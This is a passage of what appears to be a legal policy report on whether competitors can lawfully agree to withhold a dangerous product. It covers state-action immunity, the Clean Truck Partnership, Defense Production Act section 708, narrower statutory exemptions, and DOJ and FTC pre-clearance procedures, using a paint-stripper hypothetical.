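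- They had to put 50 percent into a "stabilization pool", which a committee could not sell below the market price.
- They had to put at least 20 percent into a "surplus pool", mainly for by-products.

Brown, who grew and packed raisins, had 200 tons of his own. Even if they were all of good quality, he could sell only 60 tons himself, and selling more without permission was a crime. The price growers received rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more immediately after the program took effect.

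Brown sued. The Court assumed that growers who made the same arrangement privately would have broken the Sherman Act. It upheld the program because it found no sign that Congress, which had aimed the Act at combinations of businesses, had meant it to restrain a state.

Ten growers could request a program, growers nominated most of the committee that drafted and ran it, and it took effect only if 65 percent of them agreed. But a state commission had to hold public hearings and approve the program, and it could change the terms. The governor appointed eight of the nine commissioners, and the ninth was a state official. The state also prosecuted anyone who disobeyed. The Court therefore treated the program as an act of government and the growers' vote as a condition the state had set for it.

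If a state legislature bans the cheap paint stripper, or orders A and B each to halve their sales, the companies can obey without breaking federal antitrust law. Felstead makes the same point about AI developers that stop work because a law or regulation requires it. But the Court also warned in *Parker* that a state cannot create immunity just by authorising people to violate the Sherman Act. A state law providing that "makers of paint stripper may agree on which products to withdraw" would not protect A and B from antitrust liability.

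### Clear policy and active supervision

Many state programs fall somewhere between ordering a private agreement and merely permitting it. The Supreme Court considered one in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their prices with the state and barred wholesalers from selling to shops for less. After the state charged Midcal, a wholesaler, with selling 27 cases of wine below the filed price, Midcal challenged the system and won.

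The Court set two conditions for protecting a restraint that private parties carry out. The state must have clearly stated a policy of restraining competition, and it must actively supervise what the private parties do. California met the first condition because its statute plainly required the fixed prices, but it failed the second because its officials enforced whatever prices the wine companies chose without checking whether they were reasonable.

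A statute can state the policy clearly enough without describing every restraint, if the loss of competition is a foreseeable result of what the legislature authorised. Vague or general powers are not enough. Georgia allowed local public authorities to buy hospitals, and one authority bought the main competitor of the hospital it already owned. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that permission to buy hospitals did not show that Georgia wanted local monopolies. Similarly, A and B could not rely on a law that told a state agency to promote safe household products.

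The state must also actually supervise the agreement. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), the Federal Trade Commission accused some of the country's largest title insurers of fixing fees. Title insurance protects a property buyer in case the seller did not fully own the property. The insurers set their fees through rating bureaus, private bodies that filed one rate with the state for all their members. In Wisconsin and Montana, the rate took effect unless officials objected within a set time.

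The officials checked most of the filings only for arithmetic and did not check others. One Wisconsin bureau's rate stayed in force for the seven years it took to supply information the state had requested. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither state had supervised the fees. Officials could have rejected them, but the Court later explained in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), quoting *Ticor*, that the "mere potential" for supervision is no substitute for a decision by the state.

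Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states had filed a brief opposing the insurers' broad view of immunity. A state may want some regulation without wanting to legalise a cartel, and if immunity came too easily, its legislature might legalise one by accident. The ruling also means companies can lose their protection if officials they do not control neglect their work.

### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

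North Carolina's dentists seemed to have much better protection, because the body that acted for them, the State Board of Dental Examiners, was a state agency. It licensed dentists and enforced the state's dental law. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them.

Salons and kiosks in North Carolina began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices and only occasionally about possible harm to customers. State law did not specify whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry. The Board nevertheless sent at least 47 official letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, many of them warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls that rented space to the kiosks. Non-dentists stopped offering the service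 in the state.

The FTC charged the Board with unfairly excluding competitors, and the Board argued that it was protecting public safety. The FTC rejected that defence, citing considerable evidence that non-dentists whiten teeth safely. It ordered the Board to stop sending the letters and to tell every recipient that they could seek a ruling in state court.

The Board argued in the Supreme Court that a state agency does not need state supervision, and lost 6–3. Justice Kennedy reasoned that the need for supervision depends on the risk that competitors will pursue their own interests, whatever the state calls the body they sit on. He compared a board run by practising dentists to a trade association given some of the state's power. A state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates needs active state supervision before it can claim immunity.

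The Board did not claim that the state had supervised it. It sent threatening letters instead of using other powers that would have involved a politically accountable official, so nobody outside the Board had decided that North Carolina should keep the whiteners out of the market.

The Court said that adequate supervision depends on the circumstances, but it listed four constant requirements:

- The supervisor must review the substance of the decision, not just the procedure that produced it.
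- The supervisor must have the power to veto or change the decision so that it fits state policy.
- The supervisor must actually decide, since an unused power does not count.
- The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

A state's review of a board must give "realistic assurance" that the restraint promotes state policy rather than the private interests of the people who imposed it, but the state does not have to supervise the board day by day. The Court took the quoted phrase from a 1988 case in which doctors in Astoria, Oregon, began a review of a rival surgeon's competence that threatened his right to work at the town's only hospital. They too invoked patient safety, and no state official had the power to overturn their decision.

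The justices described a "structural risk" that people who compete in a market will confuse their own interests with the public's, but they did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. The case matters for honest safety agreements because A and B may sincerely believe that the cheap stripper should come off the market and still need a disinterested official to check their judgment.

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, thought that the Board was plainly part of the state and that this should have ended the case. He noted that states had let practitioners run their own licensing boards since before the Sherman Act. He also predicted that it would be hard to decide how many practitioners it takes to control a board, or when a member counts as active in the market.

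States can solve much of this problem by arranging a real review. In 2017, for example, Mississippi created a commission of its governor, secretary of state and attorney general to review the rules of boards that practitioners control. If A and B sat on a paint-stripper safety board, a similar commission could examine the vapour tests, hear C's objections and approve or reject a ban. Its approval would protect the companies much more strongly than a governor's letter of support.

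### The cigarette makers' settlement

Dentists and title insurers acted under state statutes. In other cases, rivals have signed an agreement with the states themselves.

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states that wanted to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They also gave up several kinds of marketing, including cartoon characters, most billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, and branded clothing. Each could have only one brand-name sponsorship at a time.

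If the four companies had agreed on these marketing limits privately, they would have faced the objection that established companies can gain from agreeing to limit advertising, which is one of the main ways a small brand wins customers from a large one. But the antitrust suits focused on the payments, because the marketing limits had a clear public-health purpose and the payments changed the price of cigarettes. The major companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack in the month of the settlement.

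A price rise like that normally lets smaller competitors take customers from large companies by charging less. The settlement made this more expensive in two ways. Small manufacturers that joined within 90 days owed no annual payments unless they grew beyond a level based on their past market share. States also had a strong financial incentive to pass laws requiring manufacturers outside the settlement to put money in escrow for every cigarette they sold, in case the state sued them later.

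The wholesaler A.D. Bedell sued Philip Morris and other manufacturers, alleging that the settlement had created a cartel. In 2001 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the complaint described an antitrust violation. It also held that the state-action doctrine did not protect the companies, because the states did not supervise cigarette prices. The companies still won, because the court treated negotiating a settlement with state governments as petitioning under *Noerr-Pennington*.

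Cigarette importers then sued state officials instead of the manufacturers. In *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), they challenged the New York laws that supported the settlement. The Second Circuit revived the case after the trial judge dismissed it. The appeals judges thought the importers had described a market-sharing arrangement that New York enforced without reviewing the resulting prices. They remarked that the tobacco executives would have risked prison if they had made this arrangement without the states.

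At that stage the court had to assume that the importers' allegations were true. The importers later failed to prove their case at trial, and in 2010 the Second Circuit upheld the judgment for New York. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2007 that California's similar laws were the state's own acts and were therefore protected, like the raisin program. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement about how much supervision such laws need.

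The tobacco settlement and its marketing limits survived, but A and B should be cautious about copying it. The cigarette makers were resolving real claims by nearly every state, so they had a strong argument that they were petitioning governments. If A and B simply write a pact and ask an attorney general to sign it, they may look more like the steel companies in *Allied Tube*, which failed to convince the Supreme Court that their private restraint counted as lobbying.

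### The truck makers and California

The Clean Truck Partnership, a more recent agreement between rivals and a state, went much worse for the companies. Between 2020 and 2023, the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, adopted three sets of rules to cut pollution from trucks. Manufacturers had to sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks, reaching 100 percent of new medium and heavy vehicles from the 2036 model year. The rules also sharply reduced the nitrogen oxides that diesel engines could emit.

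California needed federal permission to enforce its own emissions standards for new vehicles. The Clean Air Act generally forbids states to set such standards, but it allows California to do so if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver.

In *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California described why truck manufacturers and the state's air regulator made a deal. The manufacturers thought the rules were too strict and wanted four years' notice of new ones. The regulator worried that the manufacturers would challenge its rules and waivers in court. After nine months of negotiation, the two sides announced the Partnership in July 2023. The regulator agreed to change some of its rules, and the manufacturers agreed to meet the rules in California and not to challenge them.

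The manufacturers also promised to comply with California's rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the waivers or the regulator's authority, even if a court decided that the state had no power to impose them.

Nebraska's attorney general sued four of the manufacturers and their trade association in November 2024. In *Attorney General Hilgers Sues Truck Manufacturers*, the attorney general called the agreement "a classic antitrust violation" that would reduce the supply of conventional trucks and raise prices. California's approval did not prevent the suit, which shows a practical weakness of relying on one state's backing.

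In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling the waivers for two of the three sets of rules. California had never obtained a waiver for the third, which contained the 100 percent requirement. The companies' promises now had much less state authority behind them.

The FTC was already investigating the Clean Truck Partnership. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025), it noted that the four manufacturers controlled about 99 percent of the American heavy-duty truck market. It did not decide whether they had broken the law, but it doubted that the state-action doctrine covered them. All four had signed a single document, so one manufacturer might try to enforce it against another and would then be doing a regulator's job without answering to voters.

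The Commission objected most strongly to what its staff called the "Dead Hand Provision", the promise to comply whatever the courts decided. If California lost its authority, the agreement might survive as a bare promise among competitors to sell fewer diesel trucks. The FTC also saw no clear way for California's elected politicians to change or end that promise if trucks became too expensive. The doctrine protects states partly because voters can punish officials who adopt a bad restraint, and a contract that outlasts the officials' authority weakens that check.

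The manufacturers had a reasonable answer for the period before June 2025. In the Nebraska Attorney General's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025), they argued that California law had obliged each of them to meet the standards, whether or not they had signed the agreement. They also denied that the agreement had affected prices or supply. The court record gives them some further support, since several makers of conventional engines stayed out of the Partnership and the agreement contained no penalties for breaking it.

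This defence is weaker for the 100 percent requirement, which California had no federal permission to enforce when the companies promised to meet it. Until the state received a waiver, which the companies may have expected long before 2036, they could not claim that a valid state rule compelled their decision.

No court ruled on these arguments. Nebraska dropped its case permanently on August 11, 2025, without any admission of wrongdoing, and the FTC closed its investigation the next day in return for written commitments. The letter from Daimler Truck North America (2025) gives their terms. Daimler promised to decide independently which trucks to sell and never to enforce the Partnership against another manufacturer. It also promised not to sign any agreement with a state that limits supply or fixes emission levels if

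- anyone other than the state can enforce it, or
- the company must obey even when the state has no authority to impose the limits.

Daimler agreed to report on its compliance within 60 days and then every year for seven years.

The investigation also had a political side. In a statement, FTC Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson (2025) presented the outcome as a victory over environmental collusion and part of the president's energy policy. An FTC with different leaders might have left the Partnership alone. Still, the worry about a promise that outlives the state's authority follows naturally from *Parker*, where the program depended entirely on the state's command.

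The manufacturers sued California on August 11, describing themselves as "caught in the crossfire". The state wanted them to honour the agreement, but the US Justice Department had just ordered three of them to stop complying with it. Companies that rely on a state AI law could end up in the same position, since federal officials have tried to override such laws.

On October 27, California sued the manufacturers for breach of contract. Four days later Judge Dena Coggins temporarily barred the state from enforcing the Partnership. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Blocked From Enforcing Clean Truck Emissions Deal* (2025), she found "serious questions" about whether federal law overrode it. Her order rested on the Clean Air Act rather than antitrust law, and she declined to block the emissions rules themselves. By June 2026 both sides had asked the court to decide the case without a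 trial, as the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* (2025) records.

A and B could structure their commitments to avoid the FTC's main objections. Each could sign its own undertaking with the state, which only the state could enforce and which would end if the state lost its power to regulate solvents. A statute would have to authorise the restriction clearly, and a disinterested official would have to review it. But the state would then have completed most of the steps needed to pass an ordinary safety rule, which would also bind C.

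## What has Congress exempted so that rivals could act together against a danger?

If no state will supervise their agreement, A and B might seek support from the federal government instead. The head of a federal agency might, for example, privately encourage both companies to stop selling the cheap stripper. American oil companies relied on similar encouragement in the 1930s.

During the Depression, small refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline sold it for whatever they could get, which pulled down prices across the Midwest. In 1935 and 1936 the major oil companies coordinated to buy up this surplus, each from one or more small refiners known as its "dancing partners". When the government prosecuted them, the companies answered that federal officials had known about and approved of the buying, and that it served the aims of the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. That act exempted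 industries from antitrust law if they followed codes that the President had approved.

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Justice Douglas wrote that the companies gained no immunity even if government employees had "winked at" the buying. Congress had required formal approval for immunity, which the companies never had. He warned that if informal encouragement were enough, national policy would be in the hands of "virtual volunteers". The Court had also struck down the Recovery Act in May 1935, so the companies had no statute to rely on for much of the period.

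The agency head's encouragement might make the Justice Department reluctant to prosecute A and B, but it would not stop their customers from suing for $130 million. The companies need an explicit exemption from Congress, except in the rare cases where courts infer immunity from federal regulation, as in *Credit Suisse*.

### Agreements that the President starts

The broadest exemption for emergencies is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. It covers voluntary agreements, which companies make at the government's request to help provide for the national defence. The FTC's example is shipping companies agreeing to make vessels available to the military in an emergency.

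The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out a long procedure:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programs. The President can delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. That official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching the industry, and needs the Attorney General's permission to go ahead.
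3. The official issues rules for making agreements, then chairs the meetings at which the companies draft one. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or their delegates, take part. The Federal Register announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, and both agencies receive a word-for-word transcript.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
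5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, publishes a written finding that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose.

The companies may then adopt plans of action, which are documents describing how they will carry out the agreement, and each plan needs the same certificate and finding. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry, and they must keep records and open them to the agencies. (If an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, the President can personally waive the consultation in the second step.)

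An agreement lasts five years unless the officials renew it, and the Attorney General or the sponsoring official can change or end it at any time. Once either ends it, the companies are protected only for what they have already done. The FTC objected to the Clean Truck Partnership mainly because the companies had promised to comply even if the state lost its authority. That objection would therefore be hard to raise against a section 708 agreement.

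In return, the companies get a defence to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. To use it, they must prove that they followed the rules, that their conduct was within the scope of the approved agreement, and that the government actively supervised it. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that they acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. The law firm Steptoe points out that the defence falls short of absolute immunity and that the agencies' approval does not strengthen it.

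Companies that act under an agreement in an emergency also have a defence to claims for breach of contract. If A had promised a wholesaler 10,000 cans and the agreement prevented delivery, A could use this defence, but it would still have to limit the wholesaler's losses as far as it could.

A and B could ask for such an agreement, but the defence covers only agreements that the President or a delegate has initiated. They would also struggle to get the required finding of a threat to national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that "national defense" has a wide meaning in the Act and includes preparing for and recovering from national emergencies. But deaths from a household solvent are a matter for product-safety regulators, and no President is likely to call them a threat to national defence.

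### Masks and reactor fuel

On March 27, 2020, President Trump delegated the power to make agreements about Covid-19 to the secretaries of health and of homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the homeland security department, then drew up an agreement for companies that made or distributed medical supplies. It took effect on August 17, nearly five months after the delegation. The first plan of action, for masks and other protective equipment, followed in December. FEMA later added plans for test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases.

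Competitors could use these plans to discuss who should make scarce supplies and which hospitals needed them first. When masks are scarce, sending a shipment to one hospital makes another wait, so the arrangement could limit particular sales, but its purpose was to get more supplies to patients. The agreement did not exist until the worst shortages of the first wave had passed, which suggests that section 708 may be too slow for a fast-moving crisis.

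The second recent example concerns fuel for nuclear reactors. In May 2025 the President ordered the Energy Secretary to seek agreements with American nuclear companies. The Energy Department issued rules for the process and scheduled the consortium's first meeting for October 14. Rorie (2025), in *DOE releases draft agreement for nuclear fuel cycle consortium*, reported that the department published a draft agreement in November and wanted to fill gaps in domestic production and rely less on foreign supplies.

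Gail Slater, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, made the required finding on December 12, according to the department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025). In April 2026 her successor approved a revised version of the agreement, described in the department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). Its three committees cover mining, conversion and enrichment; making, using and recycling fuel; and workers, supply chains and finance. The companies are thus discussing almost every stage of their business together, including subjects that would normally raise antitrust concerns.

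The published findings in both notices repeat the statutory test without explaining which milder arrangements the Justice Department considered or why they would not work. The Energy Department has also closed many of the consortium's meetings to the public. The statute permits this when the companies will discuss matters such as trade secrets or classified information, and the official may then announce a meeting up to ten days after it has happened. Competitors and customers therefore depend heavily on the officials who attend.

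### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

Most of the Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. The House passed the latest extension on September 1 as part of a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists section 708 among four provisions that have no expiry date, so it will stay in force even if most of the Act lapses.

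The expiring provisions have lapsed before, most recently on September 30, 2025. Congress revived them on November 12. The Energy Department had scheduled its first consortium meeting for a date during the lapse.

A lapse would mainly affect other powers, such as the government's power to have its orders filled before those of a company's other customers and to subsidise production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports, for example, that the administration announced $42 million in October to help complete a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. A lapse could still cause some trouble for section 708, because the Act's definition of "national defense" is in one of the parts that would expire, and lawyers would then have to argue about whether the phrase kept its wide meaning.

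A longer extension is uncertain. A House committee voted 41–0 in April to renew the expiring parts until September 2031 and to give public health emergencies more weight in the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted in August that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

### Four narrower exemptions

Congress has also written exemptions for single dangers. Four of them are close enough to a safety agreement to be worth comparing.

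| Exemption | What rivals may do together | Supervisor | Time limit | What it excludes | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television Program Improvement Act (1990) | Write and publish voluntary guidelines on television violence | None | Three years, ending in December 1993 | Boycotts, and anything beyond the guidelines, such as prices | Joint standards from three networks in 1992 |
| Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998) | Share information and agree on ways to prevent date failures in computers | None | October 1998 to July 2001 | Boycotts, dividing markets, fixing prices or output | Exchanges within industries, with no well-known court test |
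| Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (2006) | Meet and make agreements to develop, produce or distribute vaccines, drugs and similar products for emergencies | The health secretary runs meetings, and the Attorney General approves agreements | Six years at first, later extended | Setting prices, most limits on outside products, and dividing markets without express approval | Little public sign of any |
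| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Exchange information about cyber threats and help one another respond | None | December 11, 2026, after several extensions | Boycotts, price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, and exchanging prices, customer lists or competitive plans | Private exchanges that companies need not report |

The television exemption followed from the court case that ended the broadcasters' Code. After 1982, network executives told Senator Paul Simon that antitrust law prevented them from dealing with television violence together, and he persuaded Congress to remove that excuse. ABC, CBS and NBC did not publish joint standards until December 1992, two years into the three-year exemption. The standards discouraged gratuitous and excessive violence, and each network applied them to its own programmes. The exemption covered writing and publishing guidelines, so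 an agreement to punish a network that ignored them would have fallen outside it.

The 1998 Act dealt with computers that stored only the last two digits of the year and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies feared being sued if they shared information about which systems would fail. If two makers of heart monitors had discovered that their older models would stop working on January 1, 2000, the Act would have let them exchange test results, write a repair together and agree on how to install it. They would probably have lost the exemption if they had also agreed to stop selling the older models until the repair was ready, because Congress expressly excluded agreements to fix output. Congress excluded these agreements even though the date of the danger was known and the exemption would end soon after it.

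The 2006 Act has the most supervision of the four. The health secretary can call drug companies together to discuss products for a pandemic or a biological attack, and the Attorney General and the FTC may attend. To go beyond discussion, the companies submit a written agreement to the Attorney General, who consults the health secretary and the FTC chairman. The agreement must not have any substantial anticompetitive effect beyond what is reasonably necessary to make the product available. That test suits a shared vaccine factory, but rivals who wanted to keep an unsafe vaccine off the market could not easily meet it, because they would be making a product less available.

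Drug companies do not seem to have found the 2006 exemption very useful. In 2020, six of them wanted to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for Covid-19. They asked the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it intended to sue, rather than using the 2006 statute, which Congress had passed for such emergencies.

### The cybersecurity exemption and its deadlines

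The 2015 Act shows why companies may want an exemption even for conduct that is probably lawful. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies were afraid to share information about cyber threats with competitors, and published a statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. But such a statement does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* suggests that the Act made companies far more certain of their position, though it may not have changed much about what was legal.

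Congress has recently extended that certainty only for short periods. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it on November 12 in the law that ended a government shutdown. Later extensions moved the deadline to September 30, 2026, and then to December 11, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) sets out. Companies keep their protection for what they shared before a lapse, and sharing during one is not automatically illegal. But during a lapse they must rely on the agencies' 2014 statement, and a lawyer who has to approve an urgent exchange with a competitor may well refuse. Section 708 does not have this problem, though individual agreements under it still expire.

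Another difficulty is that the Act may be too narrow for AI. It protects the exchange of "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attack came from, and of measures to defend against attacks. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI developers could already use the Act to share relevant safety research, but he would prefer Congress to say so expressly. Just Security argues that the Act does not cover the newer risks from AI. The sponsors of an AI exemption proposed in July 2026 used the Act as a model.

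The competing developers could warn one another under the Act that a hacker was trying to break into their systems. If they went on to discuss when each would release its next model, the exclusion for "information regarding future competitive planning" would apply.

### Has any exemption let rivals withhold a product?

None of the four narrower exemptions clearly let competitors agree to restrict a dangerous product. The 1998 Act expressly excluded agreements on output. The 2006 Act is meant to make products available, and the 2015 Act protects information and assistance. The television guidelines probably came closest, since a network that followed them might cut a scene or drop a programme, but the exemption did not protect an agreement among networks to do so.

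Congress had good reason to be strict in the 1990, 1998 and 2015 Acts, because it gave nobody the job of supervising the companies. If rivals can meet without telling the government, a short list of forbidden subjects is one of the few ways to limit the harm they might do. Section 708, by contrast, has no such list and does not mention boycotts or limits on output. Its protection against abuse comes almost entirely from the officials who must approve, attend and supervise.

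Competing lenders once used section 708 to withhold credit. In 1951, when the Korean War was pushing up prices, the Federal Reserve Board set up a Program for Voluntary Credit Restraint under the original version of the section. Banks, life insurers and other lenders agreed to refuse loans that would add to inflation without helping defence production, such as loans to hoard goods or to buy existing businesses. Committees of lenders advised on doubtful cases, but each lender made its own decision. The program stopped in the spring of 1952.

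The program's effectiveness is hard to judge because the Federal Reserve gained more freedom to raise interest rates in the same month the program began. Congress evidently doubted the method. It barred officials from approving more credit agreements under section 708 after June 1952 and did not lift the ban until 1969.

The credit program is a useful but old precedent. It addressed inflation rather than injury, and the lenders operated under a simpler law. In 1975 Congress replaced the original exemption with a defence and added most of the present requirements for meetings, transcripts and monitoring. It also described the purpose of an agreement in terms of preparedness programs and expanding supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand". A company would have found it very difficult to explain how withholding a product served that purpose.

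Congress removed those words in 2009. An agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense", although the section's heading still refers to expanding production. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that keeping a dangerous product from the public or an enemy meets that standard as much as making more of a useful one does. But both recent agreements were meant to increase supply, and no court has considered the argument.

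To use Section 708 for a joint restriction, an administration would still need the Attorney General to find that nothing less anticompetitive would reasonably work. Opponents would ask why the government could not regulate the product itself, or let each company decide on its own after sharing test results. Participating companies would also still face competition from any rival that stayed out, because Section 708 can protect companies that keep an approved agreement but does not require others to join it.

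## Can rivals get approval before they act?

Rivals can ask the authorities about a plan before carrying it out. In the United States, an enforcement agency may tell them whether it expects to sue. Authorities in Europe and Australia have gone further and approved agreements among rivals to stop selling or advertising a product, because they judged that the benefits outweighed the lost competition.

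### What a Justice Department letter covers

Competitors can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge their proposed conduct. Under the Department's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, they must apply in writing before they act. Each company must join the request, because the letter does not apply to any that did not. They must supply all relevant documents and describe any oral agreements in detail. The Department may then ask for more information, investigate on its own or refuse to consider the request.

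The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists material that companies planning a joint venture can send up front to speed up the review. The list includes each competitor's market position, the ten largest customers, the obstacles facing newcomers, and any company documents about whether the venture is legal. Companies that send everything can hope for an answer in 60 to 90 days, though the Department calls these periods "targets, not deadlines". *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the usual wait at three to six months and warns that staff shortages may now make it longer.

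The Department can say that it does not intend to sue, decline to state its intentions, or say that it will sue (Lent and Keskey, 2020, *Competitor Collaborations During COVID-19*). A and B should expect the last answer, since they make nearly all the stripper in the region and want to agree to sell less of it. Asking also carries a risk. The Department publishes the request with its answer, and it usually releases the supporting information within 30 days unless the companies show good cause for secrecy. They can withdraw the request, but the Department may keep their documents and use them for any governmental purpose.

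A favourable letter states the Department's intentions only as of the day it is signed. The Department can still sue later, although it says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. That record would reassure executives who might otherwise fear prison.

The letter does much less to protect A and B from lawsuits by their customers. Congress gave injured customers and state attorneys general their own right to sue, and the Justice Department cannot waive it. A judge may find the Department's reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it, so White & Case's *COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations* seems optimistic in suggesting that a letter gives companies strong defences in private cases.

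Companies have not used the procedure much. The law firm Morrison Foerster counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, but fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019. In a January 2013 letter, the Justice Department said it had no present intention to challenge a joint venture that would become the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. The program stopped in 2021. On July 8, 2026, Dina Kallay, a senior department official, announced its return and invited companies to apply.

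### What the FTC will answer

The FTC has a similar procedure, in which either the commissioners or their staff issue an advisory opinion. The staff write most of these opinions, according to *Guidance From the Bureau of Competition*, a 2011 FTC staff guide. The FTC charges no fee and typically takes several months to answer.

The FTC gives opinions only on conduct that the companies plan but have not begun. If A and B have already jointly stopped selling the cheap stripper, the staff will refuse to give an opinion and may open an investigation. The FTC also ordinarily turns down questions that it could answer only after extensive investigation, clinical study or testing. This is a serious obstacle for a safety agreement, whose justification may depend on such evidence. The staff may still be able to say whether a plan looks illegal per se, since that does not require a study of the market.

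An opinion from the FTC's commissioners offers slightly more protection than a Justice Department letter. Under the FTC's rules (reproduced by CustomsMobile), the Commission can withdraw its advice but will not proceed against a company for actions it took in good-faith reliance on that advice before the withdrawal. The company must have disclosed the relevant facts and must promptly stop those actions once the advice is withdrawn. This protection does not extend to staff opinions, and neither kind of opinion binds private plaintiffs or states.

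FTC staff have cleared a rule that limited whom competitors could serve. In a letter to lawyers for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the staff said they had no present intention to recommend a challenge to a wider "independence rule" (FTC, 2010). The rule would stop accounting firms in the same network from doing certain kinds of business with companies that another firm in the network audited. Firms would lose some work, but the rule had a plausible market justification, because investors rely on an audit only if they trust the auditor. A and B cannot offer a similar justification for taking a product away from people who want it.

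### Hackers, masks and pigs

The agencies are most helpful when rivals want to share information about a danger. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, that it would not oppose a plan for members to exchange information about cyberattacks, some of it in real time. The plan excluded competitively sensitive information, such as prices.

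In an April 2014 statement, the two agencies extended that policy to every industry. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Bill Baer, called properly designed sharing "an antitrust no-brainer", as Nextgov's *Justice, FTC offer new encouragement for information sharing* (2014) reported. That October, the Department cleared TruSTAR, an online service where companies could report attacks anonymously and discuss how to stop them.

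In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On April 4 the Justice Department cleared a plan for five medical distributors to work with the government to get masks and other supplies to hospitals. In July it cleared the six makers of antibody treatments, which had promised not to share prices. Lathrop GPM's *Antitrust Division's Expedited Review of Business Conduct Related to COVID-19* notes that the fast procedure's answers did not bind the Department, a limit that also applies to the usual procedure.

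One pandemic letter came closer to a restriction on output. Outbreaks had closed meatpacking plants, leaving farmers with pigs they could neither sell nor keep. In May 2020 the Department said it would not challenge a plan by the National Pork Producers Council to work with agriculture officials and help farmers kill the animals humanely. But each farmer already had a reason to kill pigs that no plant would take, while A and B can still sell every can.

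The agencies can move quickly when officials prioritize a subject, as they did during the pandemic. Just Security argues that the usual wait of several months is too long for AI developers who discover a danger and need to discuss it immediately.

### The guidelines that disappeared

General guidelines can save companies from having to ask at all. In April 2000 the two agencies published *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how they would analyse joint work by rivals. The guidelines contained two "safety zones", in which the agencies would ordinarily not challenge an agreement:

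- The participants and their collaboration together had no more than 20 percent of each affected market.
- In research, at least three other independent efforts had the means and the incentive to do similar work.

The zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, or so plainly harmful that the agencies would challenge them without studying the market in detail. Both their market share and their promise to restrict output would have excluded A and B.

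The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and did not replace them. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, by the technology policy institute ITIF, lists the agencies' four reasons: the guidelines did not reflect two decades of court decisions, relied partly on policies the agencies had since withdrawn, used outdated methods of analysis, and did not address newer developments such as AI and algorithmic pricing. The agencies also worried that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes.

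The International Center for Law & Economics answers that the agencies never claimed the zones changed the law and only used them to tell companies which cases they would not bring. That is correct but only a partial answer, and most of the other criticisms were reasons to revise the guidelines rather than leave companies with no guidance. FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak warned in her dissent that businesses would be "grasping in the dark". Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, also dissented.

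On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. The FTC asked which topics and technologies the guidance should cover, such as information sharing and algorithmic pricing, and took comments until April 24. MLex reported that Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, told a conference that the Department was considering bringing the guidelines back. The agencies were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

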